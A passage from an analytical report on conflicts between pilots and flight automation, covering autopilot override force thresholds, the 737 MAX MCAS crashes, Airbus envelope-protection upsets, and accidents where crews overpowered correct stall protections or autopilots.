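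The same threshold also has different effects at different speeds. The NTSB noted that the MD-11's column forces were considerably lighter in cruise than at lower speeds and altitudes. If G were 60 pounds per g on the approach, a 50-pound threshold would produce a jolt of 0.8 g instead of 1.7 g. This is one argument for accepting higher thresholds near the ground, as US regulators have done. But an aircraft near the ground has less height to recover from unwanted trim.

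Designers can ease the trade-off by separating these effects. A fairly high threshold would do less harm if a cutout switch stopped the trim at once and the autopilot's resistance faded gradually.

### Force, duration and direction as evidence of intent

The accidents differ in all three measurements. The Eastern row is based on the assumption that the captain bumped the wheel, and the Japan Airlines row is based on the official account.

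| Flight | Force | Duration | Direction | What the pilot probably wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern 401 | At least 15 pounds | Probably a moment | Nose-down, against altitude hold | No change |
| American 107 | Enough to move the elevators against the autopilot | While the aircraft descended about 400 feet | Nose-up, as in the planned level-off | A faster level-off |
| Japan Airlines 706 | Over 25 pounds, perhaps 50 | About 10 seconds | Nose-up, against the autopilot's elevator section | Less speed |
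| China Airlines 140 | Over 33 pounds | 31 seconds | Nose-down, against the climb | To descend and land |
| Turkish 1951 | Enough to move the levers | Brief | Forward, against idle thrust | More thrust |

Measuring force on the controls works well for ruling out light bumps, but much less well for telling whether a pilot wants to help the autopilot or take over from it. A pilot trying to help an autopilot that isn't responding as expected may pull as hard as one trying to take over.

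Requiring force to last for a minimum time filters out short bumps, even strong ones. But it could also reject the first officer's push at Amsterdam, which was the most urgent command of the five and was short because his captain took over. The wait also delays an escape from other traffic. Even a long push doesn't prove that the pilot wants the autopilot off, as the events at Helsinki and Moscow showed.

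The direction of force on the controls is the best evidence that the pilot and the automation are working against each other, but it is weaker evidence of their goals. According to the official account, the Japan Airlines captain and the autopilot opposed each other although both were acting to reduce speed, while the American Airlines captain pulled in the direction needed to level off and still caused an upset.

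A pilot's push against the direction of the autopilot's trim is enough reason to stop the trim and alert the crew, because both steps do little harm if the push was an accident. Disconnecting the autopilot needs stronger evidence, such as a large force or a smaller one that lasts. A strong push should be treated as deliberate sooner during a stall or traffic warning, because the warning gives the pilot an obvious reason to act.

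To set these thresholds well, designers would need to know how often, how hard and for how long pilots accidentally touch the controls on ordinary flights. They would need the same measurements from surprised pilots who intend to take over, in each phase of flight and on each type of control. They would also need to know how quickly crews notice an unintended disconnection. The Federal Aviation Administration's circular gives its 25-pound figure without any of these data.

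Airlines could collect much of this from routine flight recordings, including overrides that ended safely and that accident investigators never saw. The recorders would need to measure stronger forces than the one on Japan Airlines 706, which could record only up to about half the force said to have disconnected the autopilot. But recordings don't show why pilots acted as they did, so researchers would also have to interview crews soon after the flight or stage surprises in a simulator.

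## Accidents in which the machine was wrong

In several accidents after Nagoya, a computer moved the controls because of false data, and the pilots who resisted it were right. The autopilots at Nagoya had correct data and followed the mode that a pilot had triggered. The deadliest of the later accidents were two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which together killed 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 dived into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa.

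### MCAS and its single sensor

In both crashes, a false angle-of-attack reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabilizer nose-down when the angle of attack was high. MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, so pilots could not stop it by disconnecting the autopilot.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and sit higher and further forward. The FAA (2020) explains in its review of the redesigned aircraft that these engines made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the rules allow. MCAS trimmed the nose down so that the pilot had to pull harder. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots changing over would need no simulator training, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on Lion Air 610 by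 KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

The aircraft has two angle-of-attack vanes and two flight control computers. Each computer used the vane on its own side, and only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, so MCAS acted on one vane's reading without comparing it with the other's.

### Why pulling the column did not stop it

On other 737s, pulling the column back also stops the stabilizer from trimming nose-down, because the columns have cutout switches of the kind the NTSB described after Nagoya.

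On older 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped nose-down trim. KNKT found that Boeing had modified the switches so that pulling back no longer cut the trim while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling towards a stall. Pilots who had learned on an older 737 could reasonably have expected a pull to stop the trim. Neither the flight crew manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS.

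The electric trim switch on the control wheel stopped MCAS and could reverse its trim, but using the switch also reset the system. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS trimmed again, moving the stabilizer by up to 2.5° from its current position. Boeing had assumed that pilots would keep trimming until the force on the column was gone, so that each new MCAS command would start from a trimmed aircraft.

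The pilot's switch was also slower. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27° a second, while the Lion Air captain at one point regained 1.6° in eight seconds, or 0.2° a second. If MCAS runs for m seconds and the pilot then trims for p seconds, the stabilizer's net movement in the nose-up direction is

0.2p − 0.27m

To undo an MCAS command, the pilot has to trim for about a third longer than MCAS did. A full 2.5° command takes about nine seconds, and undoing it takes more than 12.

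### Lion Air 610

The left vane on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21° too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, and mechanics in Denpasar had installed it the day before the accident. The installation test should have revealed the error, but KNKT could not establish that the mechanics had carried out the test successfully.

As the nose lifted on take-off, the captain's column began to vibrate, which is the 737's stall warning. The displays showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. A message that the angle-of-attack vanes disagreed would have been more useful, but it could not appear on this aircraft because the display software had wrongly tied it to an optional indicator that only about a fifth of airlines had selected. Boeing found the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

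Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to trim nose-down. The captain trimmed back, and this happened more than 20 times in five minutes. He usually returned the stabilizer to a setting above 5 units. (One unit is one degree of stabilizer travel, and lower numbers are more nose-down.) Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain did not tell him about the repeated trimming, even when asking him to take control.

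The setting was 5.4 units when MCAS next activated. The table shows what followed in the last minute.

| Time (UTC) | Trim input | Setting afterwards | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 3.4 | – |
| 23:31:08 | First officer, 1 second | 3.5 | – |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS, 3 seconds, then first officer, 1 second | 2.9 | 65 pounds (29 kg) |
| 23:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds | 3.4 | – |
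| 23:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds (37 kg) |
| 23:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 | – |
| 23:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds (42 kg) |
| 23:31:46 | First officer, 2 seconds | – | – |

By the time the setting reached 0.3, MCAS had run for 23 seconds and the first officer had trimmed nose-up for eight. At the rates above, the stabilizer should have moved about 4.6° nose-down, close to the recorded 5.1°. The first officer's pull on the control column reached 103 pounds (47 kilograms), but by then the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

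KNKT linked the first officer's short trim inputs to earlier difficulties in his training. But he pulled the control column in the right direction, with more force than a pilot should have to use. Pulling the column could not stop the automatic trim on this aircraft, and he did not know when he took over that the captain had been countering it.

### Boeing's hazard assessment

Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing therefore did not have to do the detailed failure analyses that, in KNKT's view, could have exposed the weakness of relying on one vane.

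The rating rested partly on simulator tests that were milder than the real failure. Boeing's pilots were tested on a stabilizer movement of 0.6°, the most MCAS could command at high speed, but not on the 2.5° it could command at low speed. The tests reproduced only the stabilizer movement, not the vibrating column and conflicting airspeeds that a false vane reading would also cause. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected the pilot to correct each one promptly with trim.

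The moment balance from the first section shows why repeated commands matter. With its illustrative constants, each degree of stabilizer takes two degrees of elevator to offset. A single 2.5° command therefore needs 5° of elevator, and three need 15°, which would be all the travel available if the elevator moved as far up as it does down. When investigators tried the failure in Boeing's engineering simulator, one participant described the column as "too heavy" after two full commands without trimming back.

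### The cut-out switches and the trim wheel

Pilots could also cut power to the trim motor with either of two cut-out switches behind the thrust levers. Another Lion Air crew had done this on the same aircraft the previous evening, flying from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty vane. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving, and the captain cut the power. He later restored it, but the nose dropped again, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel and landed safely.

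The cut-out switches could work, but the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. In his report after landing, the captain did not mention the stall warning, the runaway trim or the switches. Neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned how he had regained control.

The switches cut off the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS, because both used the same motor. The pilots could then move the stabilizer only by turning the trim wheel, which is mechanically connected to it.

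The Ethiopian crew ran into this drawback. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2019), they moved the switches after MCAS had trimmed nose-down twice and they had only partly reversed the trim. The stabilizer stayed at about 2.3 units. The first officer tried to trim by hand and told the captain that it was not working.

Take-off thrust was still set, and the captain's airspeed indicator rose to about 340 knots, the type's maximum operating speed, while the other side read at least 20 knots more. The air load on the stabilizer grows with the square of the speed, so it is about 1.8 times as great at 340 knots as at 250. The pilots added to the load by pulling on the column, because the raised elevators pushed the tail down against the direction in which the trim wheel had to move it. Leeham News, an aviation news site quoted in the forum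 thread *Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashes between Addis Ababa and Nairobi*, concluded that at such speeds even a slight trim error could make the wheel impossible to move.

The crew then seem to have restored electrical power. They made two brief nose-up trim inputs. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1.0, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes Ethiopia's final report, which gives the repeated MCAS inputs as the probable cause. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. The NTSB also found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off,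 and that Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months before the crash.

In its emergency directive after the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots to use the cut-out switches and noted that they could first remove the column force with electric trim. A crew who did that early, at a moderate speed, would probably have kept control. But the FAA presented the trimming as optional, and a crew who used the switches too soon lost the easiest way to correct the trim.

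### Limiting what MCAS can do

The FAA cleared a redesigned MAX to fly again in November 2020. An independent panel had reviewed the redesign for the agency in *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). EASA approved the aircraft's return in Europe in January 2021, with its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

| Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|
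| Used one vane | Compares both, and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5° |
| Could act again after each use of the pilot's trim switch | Acts once, and cannot act again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
| Moved the stabilizer by a set amount from any starting position | Stops at a position that leaves enough elevator for the pilot to control pitch with the column alone |

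Boeing also added a monitor that compares the two computers' trim commands and stops erroneous ones, and made the vane-disagreement message work on every MAX. It wrote or revised eight emergency procedures, and the FAA required new training.

Comparing the vanes would have prevented the activations in both accidents. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out that the aircraft can fly without MCAS, so the software can switch itself off when the vanes disagree. Switching off a function the aircraft needed would be a harder choice.

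The limit on trim protects a crew who never identify the fault, because they can still hold the nose up by pulling, whereas a cut-out switch helps only if the crew work out what is wrong, remember the procedure and act before the forces grow too large. Boeing's *737 Updates* says the new MCAS can never add more trim than the column can counteract. In effect, Boeing restored the principle that a pilot's force on the controls should prevail, at least over MCAS.

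The limit also makes the trim wheel less important. After tests and analysis, the FAA accepted that the force needed to turn the wheel met the rules up to the maximum operating speed. That finding does not fully cover the Ethiopian flight, which was above the maximum operating speed when the crew most needed the wheel.

### Qantas 72, 7 October 2008

Boeing could limit MCAS because its purpose was only to change how the column felt. Airbus's envelope protection is meant to work even when a pilot pulls the sidestick fully back, so letting the pilot override it with the stick would defeat its purpose. Its designers relied instead on checking the data, using three angle-of-attack sensors and three air data units.

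A Qantas A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 303 passengers when one of its air data units began sending short bursts of wrong values. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down in response to a falsely high angle-of-attack reading. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau describes the fault in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

The computers had a filter for such bursts. When one unit's angle of attack suddenly differed from the others, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to current data. This filtered out a single short spike, but if another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as real. One faulty unit could therefore trigger the protection even when the other two were working properly.

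The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick. The aircraft did not respond at first, but the false command lasted less than two seconds, and he then levelled the aircraft. The pitch-down threw most people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. A second, smaller pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew recovered again and diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia.

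The pilots were right to resist the false command, but their resistance did not cancel it, and it ended only when the bad data stopped. Investigators never found what had set off the faulty unit, but Airbus redesigned the filter. According to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, this was the only known pitch-down from this cause in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That is a very good record for a protection that can override the pilot, although nobody knows how many stalls it prevented in the same period.

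### Lufthansa 1829, 5 November 2014

Sensor faults are harder to detect when sensors fail together. A Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors stuck, one at 4.2° and the other a minute later at 4.6°, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. Because the stuck sensors nearly agreed, the computers used their readings instead of the correct reading from the third.

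Neither reading was alarming in itself. But the angle at which the protection takes over falls as the Mach number rises, and during the climb it fell to the stuck readings. The computers then lowered the nose to reduce the measured angle of attack, which could not change because the sensors were stuck. In a later warning to crews, which pilots reproduced in the forum thread *OEB Alpha Prot*, Airbus said that lowering the nose can increase the Mach number, which reduces the threshold further and prolongs the nose-down command. In the worst case, even pulling the sidestick fully back would not stop it.

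The crew had already disconnected the autopilot, but the protection also works in manual flight. The aircraft lost some 4,000 feet in about a minute before the crew stopped the descent near 27,000 feet, according to Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU (2015). They then had to keep pulling back to hold the nose up.

The crew regained normal control with help from the ground. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014, loss of 4000 feet* recounts that Lufthansa's maintenance staff first suggested switching off air data unit 3. This had no effect, so the crew switched it back on. Unit 3 was presumably the one with the working sensor, so switching it off left the two wrong sensors in agreement. Twelve minutes later the staff recognised the stuck readings and suggested switching off unit 2. This put the aircraft into alternate law, a simpler set of control rules without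 this protection, and the crew no longer had to pull back on the sidestick. (According to a summary of the BFU interim report, the crew switched off two units.) They landed safely in Munich.

Like the earlier Lion Air crew, these pilots had a way to disable the faulty function. But pulling harder on the controls did not help them find it, and they first switched off the wrong unit. They had time to try again because they were high up and could hold the aircraft level in the meantime. The same fault near the ground could have caused a crash.

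### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down in smooth air. According to preliminary NTSB figures in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, 22 people had minor injuries and the aircraft lost about 100 feet. The airline traced the pitch-down to one of the two computers that control the elevators and ailerons. The crew diverted to Tampa.

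The pilots and the computer do not seem to have given conflicting commands. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, says that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably occurred as control switched from one of these computers to the other. The airline's report, which AeroInside also quotes, confirms that the autopilot stayed on. The autopilot was correcting another automatic function's error, so a pilot who followed the old advice to disconnect the autopilot at the first surprise would have removed that correction.

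In November 2025, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and recalled about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. Most needed only a return to earlier software. EASA made the fix mandatory with an emergency directive, which also barred airlines from reinstalling the affected computers in corrected aircraft. The directive applied to particular aircraft and did not change the general certification rules.

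### Authority over unchecked sensors

Adding sensors helps only as far as they fail separately. Let q be the chance that one sensor gives a dangerously false reading on a flight, and j the chance that a single cause, such as ice, does the same to two sensors at once. For a computer that acts only when two sensors agree,

chance of false action ≈ q² + j

If q is one in 100,000 and j is one in ten million, a computer with one sensor would act falsely on one flight in 100,000. With two sensors, independent failures would cause a false action on one flight in ten billion, and joint failures would cause one on one flight in ten million. Almost all the remaining risk comes from joint failures, and another sensor of the same type would do little to reduce it. A check against a different kind of measurement, such as the aircraft's weight, speed and load factor, would reduce it more, because ice on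 the vanes would not affect that check in the same way.

These cases weaken the argument for hard limits most where the computer has no way to check for a failed sensor, because a bad sensor can keep it wrong for the rest of a flight. If the computer cannot distinguish a real stall from a sensor failure, it is usually safer for it to give up the power to overrule the pilot, warn the crew and leave them with an aircraft they can fly.

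The pilot's resistance is also evidence that the sensor reading is false. Suppose that a false reading causes one MCAS activation in 1,000, and that pilots trim against all of these activations but only one in ten of the others. Each time the pilot trims back, the odds that the reading is false become ten times higher. They start at about 1 to 1,000, are about even after three reversals and reach about 100 to 1 after five. The Lion Air captain trimmed back more than 20 times, and each reversal caused MCAS to start again.

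That calculation overstates a pilot's reliability because it treats each reversal as an independent judgement. A pilot who has misunderstood the situation may resist a correct machine as persistently as a pilot who is right would resist a faulty one.

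## Accidents in which the crew was wrong

In three accidents between 1972 and 2019, pilots switched off or overpowered an automatic function that was acting safely. Two involved a stick pusher, an anti-stall device. In the third, a first officer pushed against an autopilot that was starting a harmless climb.

### British European Airways 548 at Staines, 18 June 1972

British European Airways flight 548, a Hawker Siddeley Trident, left London Heathrow for Brussels and crashed near Staines 150 seconds after starting its take-off run, killing all 118 people on board. The aircraft had no cockpit voice recorder, so the AAIB's *Report of the Public Inquiry* (1973) relies mainly on flight data.

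The Trident had movable surfaces called droops along the front edge of its wings, which let it fly more slowly without stalling. Pilots were supposed to leave them extended until the aircraft reached 225 knots. At second 114, with the aircraft at 162 knots, somebody retracted them, raising the stalling speed by about 30 knots. The inquiry thought the captain had probably mistaken the droop lever for the flap lever. He had severe heart disease and was probably in pain.

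The stick pusher operated two seconds later. A compressed-air ram drove both control columns forward, the autopilot disconnected and the nose dropped. The push ended once the angle of attack had fallen, but the trim stayed where the autopilot had left it, so the nose rose again. The pusher operated twice more, at seconds 124 and 127. At second 128 one pilot pulled a lever that switched the pusher off. The aircraft pitched up and stalled, too low to recover. A photograph in the National Archives shows the lever still in the pulled position.

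The pusher was right all three times, but the crew had reasons to doubt it. They had learned in training that a stall develops gradually, with the stick shaker vibrating the column well before the pusher operates. Here the shaker and pusher operated about half a second apart. The aircraft was in cloud, its attitude was normal and its speed would have been safe with the droops out. An amber light showed that the droops were in the wrong position, but the pilots flying were probably watching their speed and attitude. When the inquiry's members tried the same situation in a simulator, they missed the warning lights too, although they knew what was coming.

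The stick shaker's poor early record may also have damaged the pusher's reputation. The shaker needed a signal from only one of the two angle-of-attack probes, whereas the pusher needed both. If each probe independently gave a false signal on one flight in 1,000, the shaker would operate falsely on about one flight in 500 and the pusher on one in a million. According to the AAIB report, it is doubtful that anyone had explained this difference clearly enough. Until 1966, pilots were told to switch off the whole system, including the pusher, if they suspected a false stick shake.

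One Trident captain, worried about this, used to ask his co-pilots what they would do if the stick shaker went off. More than half said they would pull the override lever. After the accident the airline asked 21 captains how their co-pilots had reacted to real stall warnings, and all 21 said they were satisfied. Pilots may behave better than they predict, or the captains may have been reluctant to criticise colleagues so soon after a crash.

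The inquiry called the decision to switch off the pusher "inevitable", given what the crew knew. They could still have recovered by extending the droops again or by holding the column forward after the pusher had moved it there. But to do either, they had to believe that the aircraft was stalling, and only the pusher clearly indicated this.

### Colgan Air 3407, 12 February 2009

Colgan Air flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, was approaching Buffalo, New York, at night with the autopilot holding its altitude. The captain reduced power to slow down, and neither pilot noticed how far the speed was falling. The autopilot kept trimming the nose up to maintain altitude. The table is based on the flight data in the NTSB report.

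| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:16:21 | Speed is about 145 knots |
| 22:16:27.4 | Stick shaker operates at 131 knots, and the autopilot disconnects |
| 22:16:27.8 | Control columns move back |
| 22:16:29 | Power levers move forward, but not to full rated power |
| 22:16:34 | Stick pusher operates; the first officer starts raising the flaps |
| 22:16:38 | Speed is about 100 knots |
| 22:16:40 | Stick pusher operates again, after a roll of 105° to the right |
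| 22:16:50 | Stick pusher operates a third time, in a steep descent |
| 22:16:54 | Recording ends |

The aircraft hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

The stick shaker activated while the captain could still recover. The crew had set a switch for icing conditions that triggered the warning at a higher speed, about 20 knots higher according to FlightGlobal, and ice had only minimally affected the aircraft's performance. The captain then caused the stall by pulling on the column, according to the findings reproduced in the FAA's *Colgan Findings* (2022).

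Bombardier designed the stick pusher so that pilots could overpower it, and the captain did. According to an NTSB presentation on the accident, he kept pulling after each of its three activations. The FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, an account of the accident, describes the control column as fully back. Investigators thought his actions were more consistent with startle and confusion than with his training.

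The switch may have added to the confusion. With it on, the crew should have planned to land at 138 knots, but they had planned for 118, the speed for an aircraft without ice. When the shaker operated at 131 knots, the aircraft was still 13 knots above their planned landing speed so, as at Staines, a correct warning came at a speed that could have seemed safe.

Another Colgan crew made the same mistake with the switch less than a month later, while approaching Burlington, Vermont. The stick shaker activated at about 130 to 135 knots. The first officer called out "airspeed", and the captain lowered the nose and added power. The warning lasted less than five seconds, and the crew landed normally.

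Colgan 3407 is strong evidence against relying on a limit that pilots can override, because the captain overpowered the stick pusher three times. But making the pusher impossible to overpower might not have prevented the crash. It operates only after the wing has stalled, and by then the aircraft was already rolling out of control at low altitude. A limit that pilots cannot override, like the A320's, would have acted several seconds sooner.

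### Atlas Air 3591, 23 February 2019

Atlas Air flight 3591, a Boeing 767 carrying cargo from Miami to Houston, was descending through about 6,300 feet some 40 miles from the airport when go-around mode came on. According to the NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water, Atlas Air Inc. Flight 3591* (2020), the first officer probably had his left hand on the speedbrake lever, as the airline's procedure required, and turbulence knocked his wrist or watch against the go-around switch.

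The autopilot and autothrottle were already on and stayed on until the crash. Over six seconds they added thrust and raised the nose to about 4°. The aircraft would have climbed away if neither pilot had done anything. Instead, the first officer retracted the speedbrakes and pushed the column forward.

A pilot could override the autopilot on this 767 by applying more than 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of force to the column, but this did not disconnect it. That is a little surprising, because the NTSB's letter after Nagoya had said that pilots could disconnect Boeing autopilots by force, unlike those on Airbus aircraft. The elevators followed the first officer's push, and the nose went down to 49° below the horizon.

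The captain had been setting up the approach and talking to air traffic control. He began pulling on his own column 15 seconds after the mode change but did not say that he was taking control, and the first officer kept pushing. The two columns separate when either pilot applies a force of about 70 pounds (32 kilograms), and each then controls the elevator on its own side. For ten seconds the pilots moved the elevators in opposite directions while the dive steepened.

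The aircraft probably came out of the cloud at about 3,000 feet, and both pilots seem to have pulled back, but too late to avoid the crash. The aircraft hit a marsh at more than 400 knots, 32 seconds after the mode change, killing both pilots and a third pilot who was travelling as a passenger. The ground-proximity system would not have given a warning in time, according to a simulation by its manufacturer. The NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration to study whether airliners could use a version of the military's automatic ground-collision system.

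An autopilot that disconnected under force would not have stopped the first officer from diving. At best, the disconnect warning might have alerted the captain sooner. The accident is a counterexample to the view that a pilot's force should always prevail, because the first officer did overpower the autopilot, and doing so destroyed the aircraft.

### How acceleration can feel like pitching up

The first officer said the aircraft was stalling, although it was flying at more than 250 knots with a negative angle of attack. The NTSB concluded that he had probably experienced a somatogravic illusion, in which forward acceleration feels like the nose rising.

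The organs in the inner ear that detect acceleration cannot distinguish it from gravity. When an aircraft flies steadily with its nose up, the seat back carries part of the pilot's weight. When the aircraft accelerates in level flight, the seat back pushes the pilot forward. Without a visible horizon, the two can feel the same.

Let n_x be the forward push on the pilot and n_z the upward push, both as fractions of the pilot's weight. If the brain treats the combined force as gravity alone, the pitch the pilot feels is

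felt pitch = arctan(n_x / n_z)

In steady flight this gives the true pitch. During acceleration it gives too high a value, and pushing the column forward increases the error by reducing the upward push, n_z. The recorded forward acceleration on the Atlas flight peaked at 0.27 g, which the table combines with illustrative values of n_z.

| Upward push, n_z | Felt pitch |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15° nose-up |
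| 0.5 | 28° nose-up |
| 0.25 | 47° nose-up |
| 0 | 90° nose-up |

A pilot who wrongly feels that the aircraft is climbing may push the nose down to correct it. This makes the false climb feel steeper, so pushing harder seems right. If the normal load factor (n_z) becomes negative, the pilot may feel that the aircraft is tumbling backwards.

The illusion is inferred from the timing of the first officer's inputs and his words, and it does not fully explain the accident. His instruments were working, and pilots learn to trust them over their senses. He also had a long record of reacting impulsively to surprises in training, some of which he had concealed from Atlas. But the autothrottle's acceleration probably started the illusion, so the automation was not entirely harmless.

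### Atlas Air 3591 and Nagoya compared

Both accidents began when a first officer accidentally selected go-around mode and then pushed against the autopilot.

| | China Airlines 140 | Atlas Air 3591 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Final approach, about 1,070 feet | Descent, about 6,300 feet |
| Visibility | Dark but clear, with the runway in sight | Probably in cloud |
| Autopilot at the mode change | Off; switched on 13 seconds later | On |
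| Awareness of the mode | Captain read it aloud | Neither pilot seems to have noticed |
| Reason for the push | To return to the glide path | Probably a false feeling of pitching up |
| Effect of the push on the autopilot | Did not disconnect it | Did not disconnect it |
| Main danger | Stabilizer trimmed almost fully nose-up | The push itself |
| Captain's intervention | Took control after 58 seconds | Pulled after 15 seconds without announcing it |
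| Result | Pitch-up to about 53° and a stall | Dive at up to 49° nose-down |
| Mode change to impact | 100 seconds | 32 seconds |

The Nagoya first officer was trying to land, which was a reasonable goal. The Atlas first officer had no goal that required pushing the control column forward, so his input would have been wrong with the autopilot on or off.

The two accidents also call for different remedies. An autopilot that disconnected when a pilot applied force to the controls would have protected the Nagoya crew from the automatic trim, but it would have left the Atlas crew in the same dive. The Atlas first officer needed to let go of the controls. Letting go would also have worked at Nagoya in the first few seconds, when the autopilots could still have flown an ordinary go-around, but once the stabilizer was nose-up, letting go would have caused the pitch-up.

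### Conflicts that end well

Records can be misleading about how often the crew or the automation is right. Before the Staines accident, the airline had already had a similar event and filed it as a mechanical fault.

On 8 May 1970 another Trident, call sign Foxtrot Hotel, was climbing out of Heathrow when the stick pusher operated twice because the crew had retracted the equivalent of the droops too early. The co-pilot was turning to pull the override lever when he noticed the gauge and extended them again. The pusher probably helped save the aircraft, but the captain's report described the crew finding the lever in the wrong position, as if it had moved by itself. The airline's safety review called the event a "droop failure". One government body treated it as a mechanical defect and therefore not its concern, while an inspector for the airworthiness authority found no mechanical fault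 and did not pursue it.

In an earlier event, in December 1968, a captain leaving Paris Orly retracted the droops too soon, and the first officer pushed the nose down before any warning sounded. He did not report it until a confidential reporting scheme began in 1970. The airline left confidential reports out of its cross-index, so its safety staff never connected this event with the later one. The inquiry thought that the same captain had probably commanded both flights.

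The AAIB report also reconstructs the pusher's record from 1965 to 1973. Of eight activations in the air, four were certainly genuine, one very likely was, and three were false. None of the false ones occurred in the six years before Staines. The record for the stick shaker is less reliable because pilots mostly reported only the activations they thought were false. Two pilots realised while giving evidence that the activations they had thought false were probably genuine.

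The record of accidental go-arounds is similarly incomplete. The NTSB found 11 reports of them from 1990 to 2017 in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which relies on voluntary reports from crews. None involved a 767. All 11 crews corrected the problem, although one Boeing 747 slowed until its stick shaker activated. Four other known cases ended badly: Nagoya, Atlas, the severe pitch-up at Helsinki in 1989, and an MD-83 at Kajaani, Finland, in 1994, whose crew landed too fast and ran off the runway.

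Crews have little reason to report an accidental go-around that they correct by pressing a button, so those figures, in which more than a quarter of accidental go-arounds end badly, probably overstate the risk. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the share of corrected events that crews report, which nobody knows.

| Corrected events reported | Corrected events in total | Share of all events ending badly |
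|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 27% |
| One in 10 | 110 | 3.5% |
| One in 100 | 1,100 | 0.4% |

Even these percentages are only rough, because the four bad cases come from several countries and the 11 reports from one country's database.

### What routine flights can add

Airlines can look for the missing cases by asking staff to report their own mistakes, searching flight recordings by computer for values outside set limits, and having trained observers watch ordinary flights from the cockpit. The NTSB report on Colgan explains that observers also record problems the crew handled successfully, which the other two methods may miss. The Burlington crew's quick recovery is the kind of event an observer would record, and an airline examiner happened to be on board.

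Observation works best for common problems. If a conflict occurs on one flight in 10,000, observers auditing 500 flights have about a 95% chance of seeing none. Pilots may also fly more carefully when someone is watching. Recordings cover many more flights but don't show the crew's reasons.

Flight recordings can reveal a danger before it causes an accident. By December 1971, British European Airways had found from its flight recorders that some crews were raising the flaps too early. A draft bulletin warned that the other pilot might then reach for the flap lever out of habit and retract the droops by mistake. The airline published the bulletin in July 1972, a month after the Staines accident.

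Estimates from small samples can also vary widely. After the accident, British officials studied recordings to find out how often a Trident would fall 20 knots below its target speed in the climb. They estimated about one flight in 1,000 from a sample of 100 flights in 1968, but no more than about one in 10,000 from 34 flights in early 1972. No flight in the later sample had fallen more than 12 knots below target, so the second estimate was an extrapolation.

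### Why counting accidents cannot settle who should prevail

A conflict between the crew and the autopilot usually causes an accident only if the side that is wrong prevails. Accident files therefore contain cases in which a mistaken crew or a mistaken autopilot prevailed, but omit most conflicts in which the side that was right did.

| | Crew is right | Crew is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Crew prevails** | Usually leaves no record | Staines, Colgan, Atlas |
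| **Automation prevails** | Lion Air, Bilbao | Usually leaves no record |

The Air Force counts the crashes its ground-collision system prevents, but such counts are rare. The Nagoya accident does not fit the table because neither the crew nor the autopilot fully prevailed.

The missing outcomes matter because the aircraft's design affects which accidents happen. Suppose that 10,000 conflicts occur, that the crew is right in 90% of them, and that one in ten conflicts won by the wrong side ends in an accident. The rows below differ only in how often the design lets the crew win.

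| Crew prevails in | Accidents with the crew wrong | Accidents with the automation wrong | Share with the crew wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of conflicts | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 50% of conflicts | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| 5% of conflicts | 5 | 855 | 1% |

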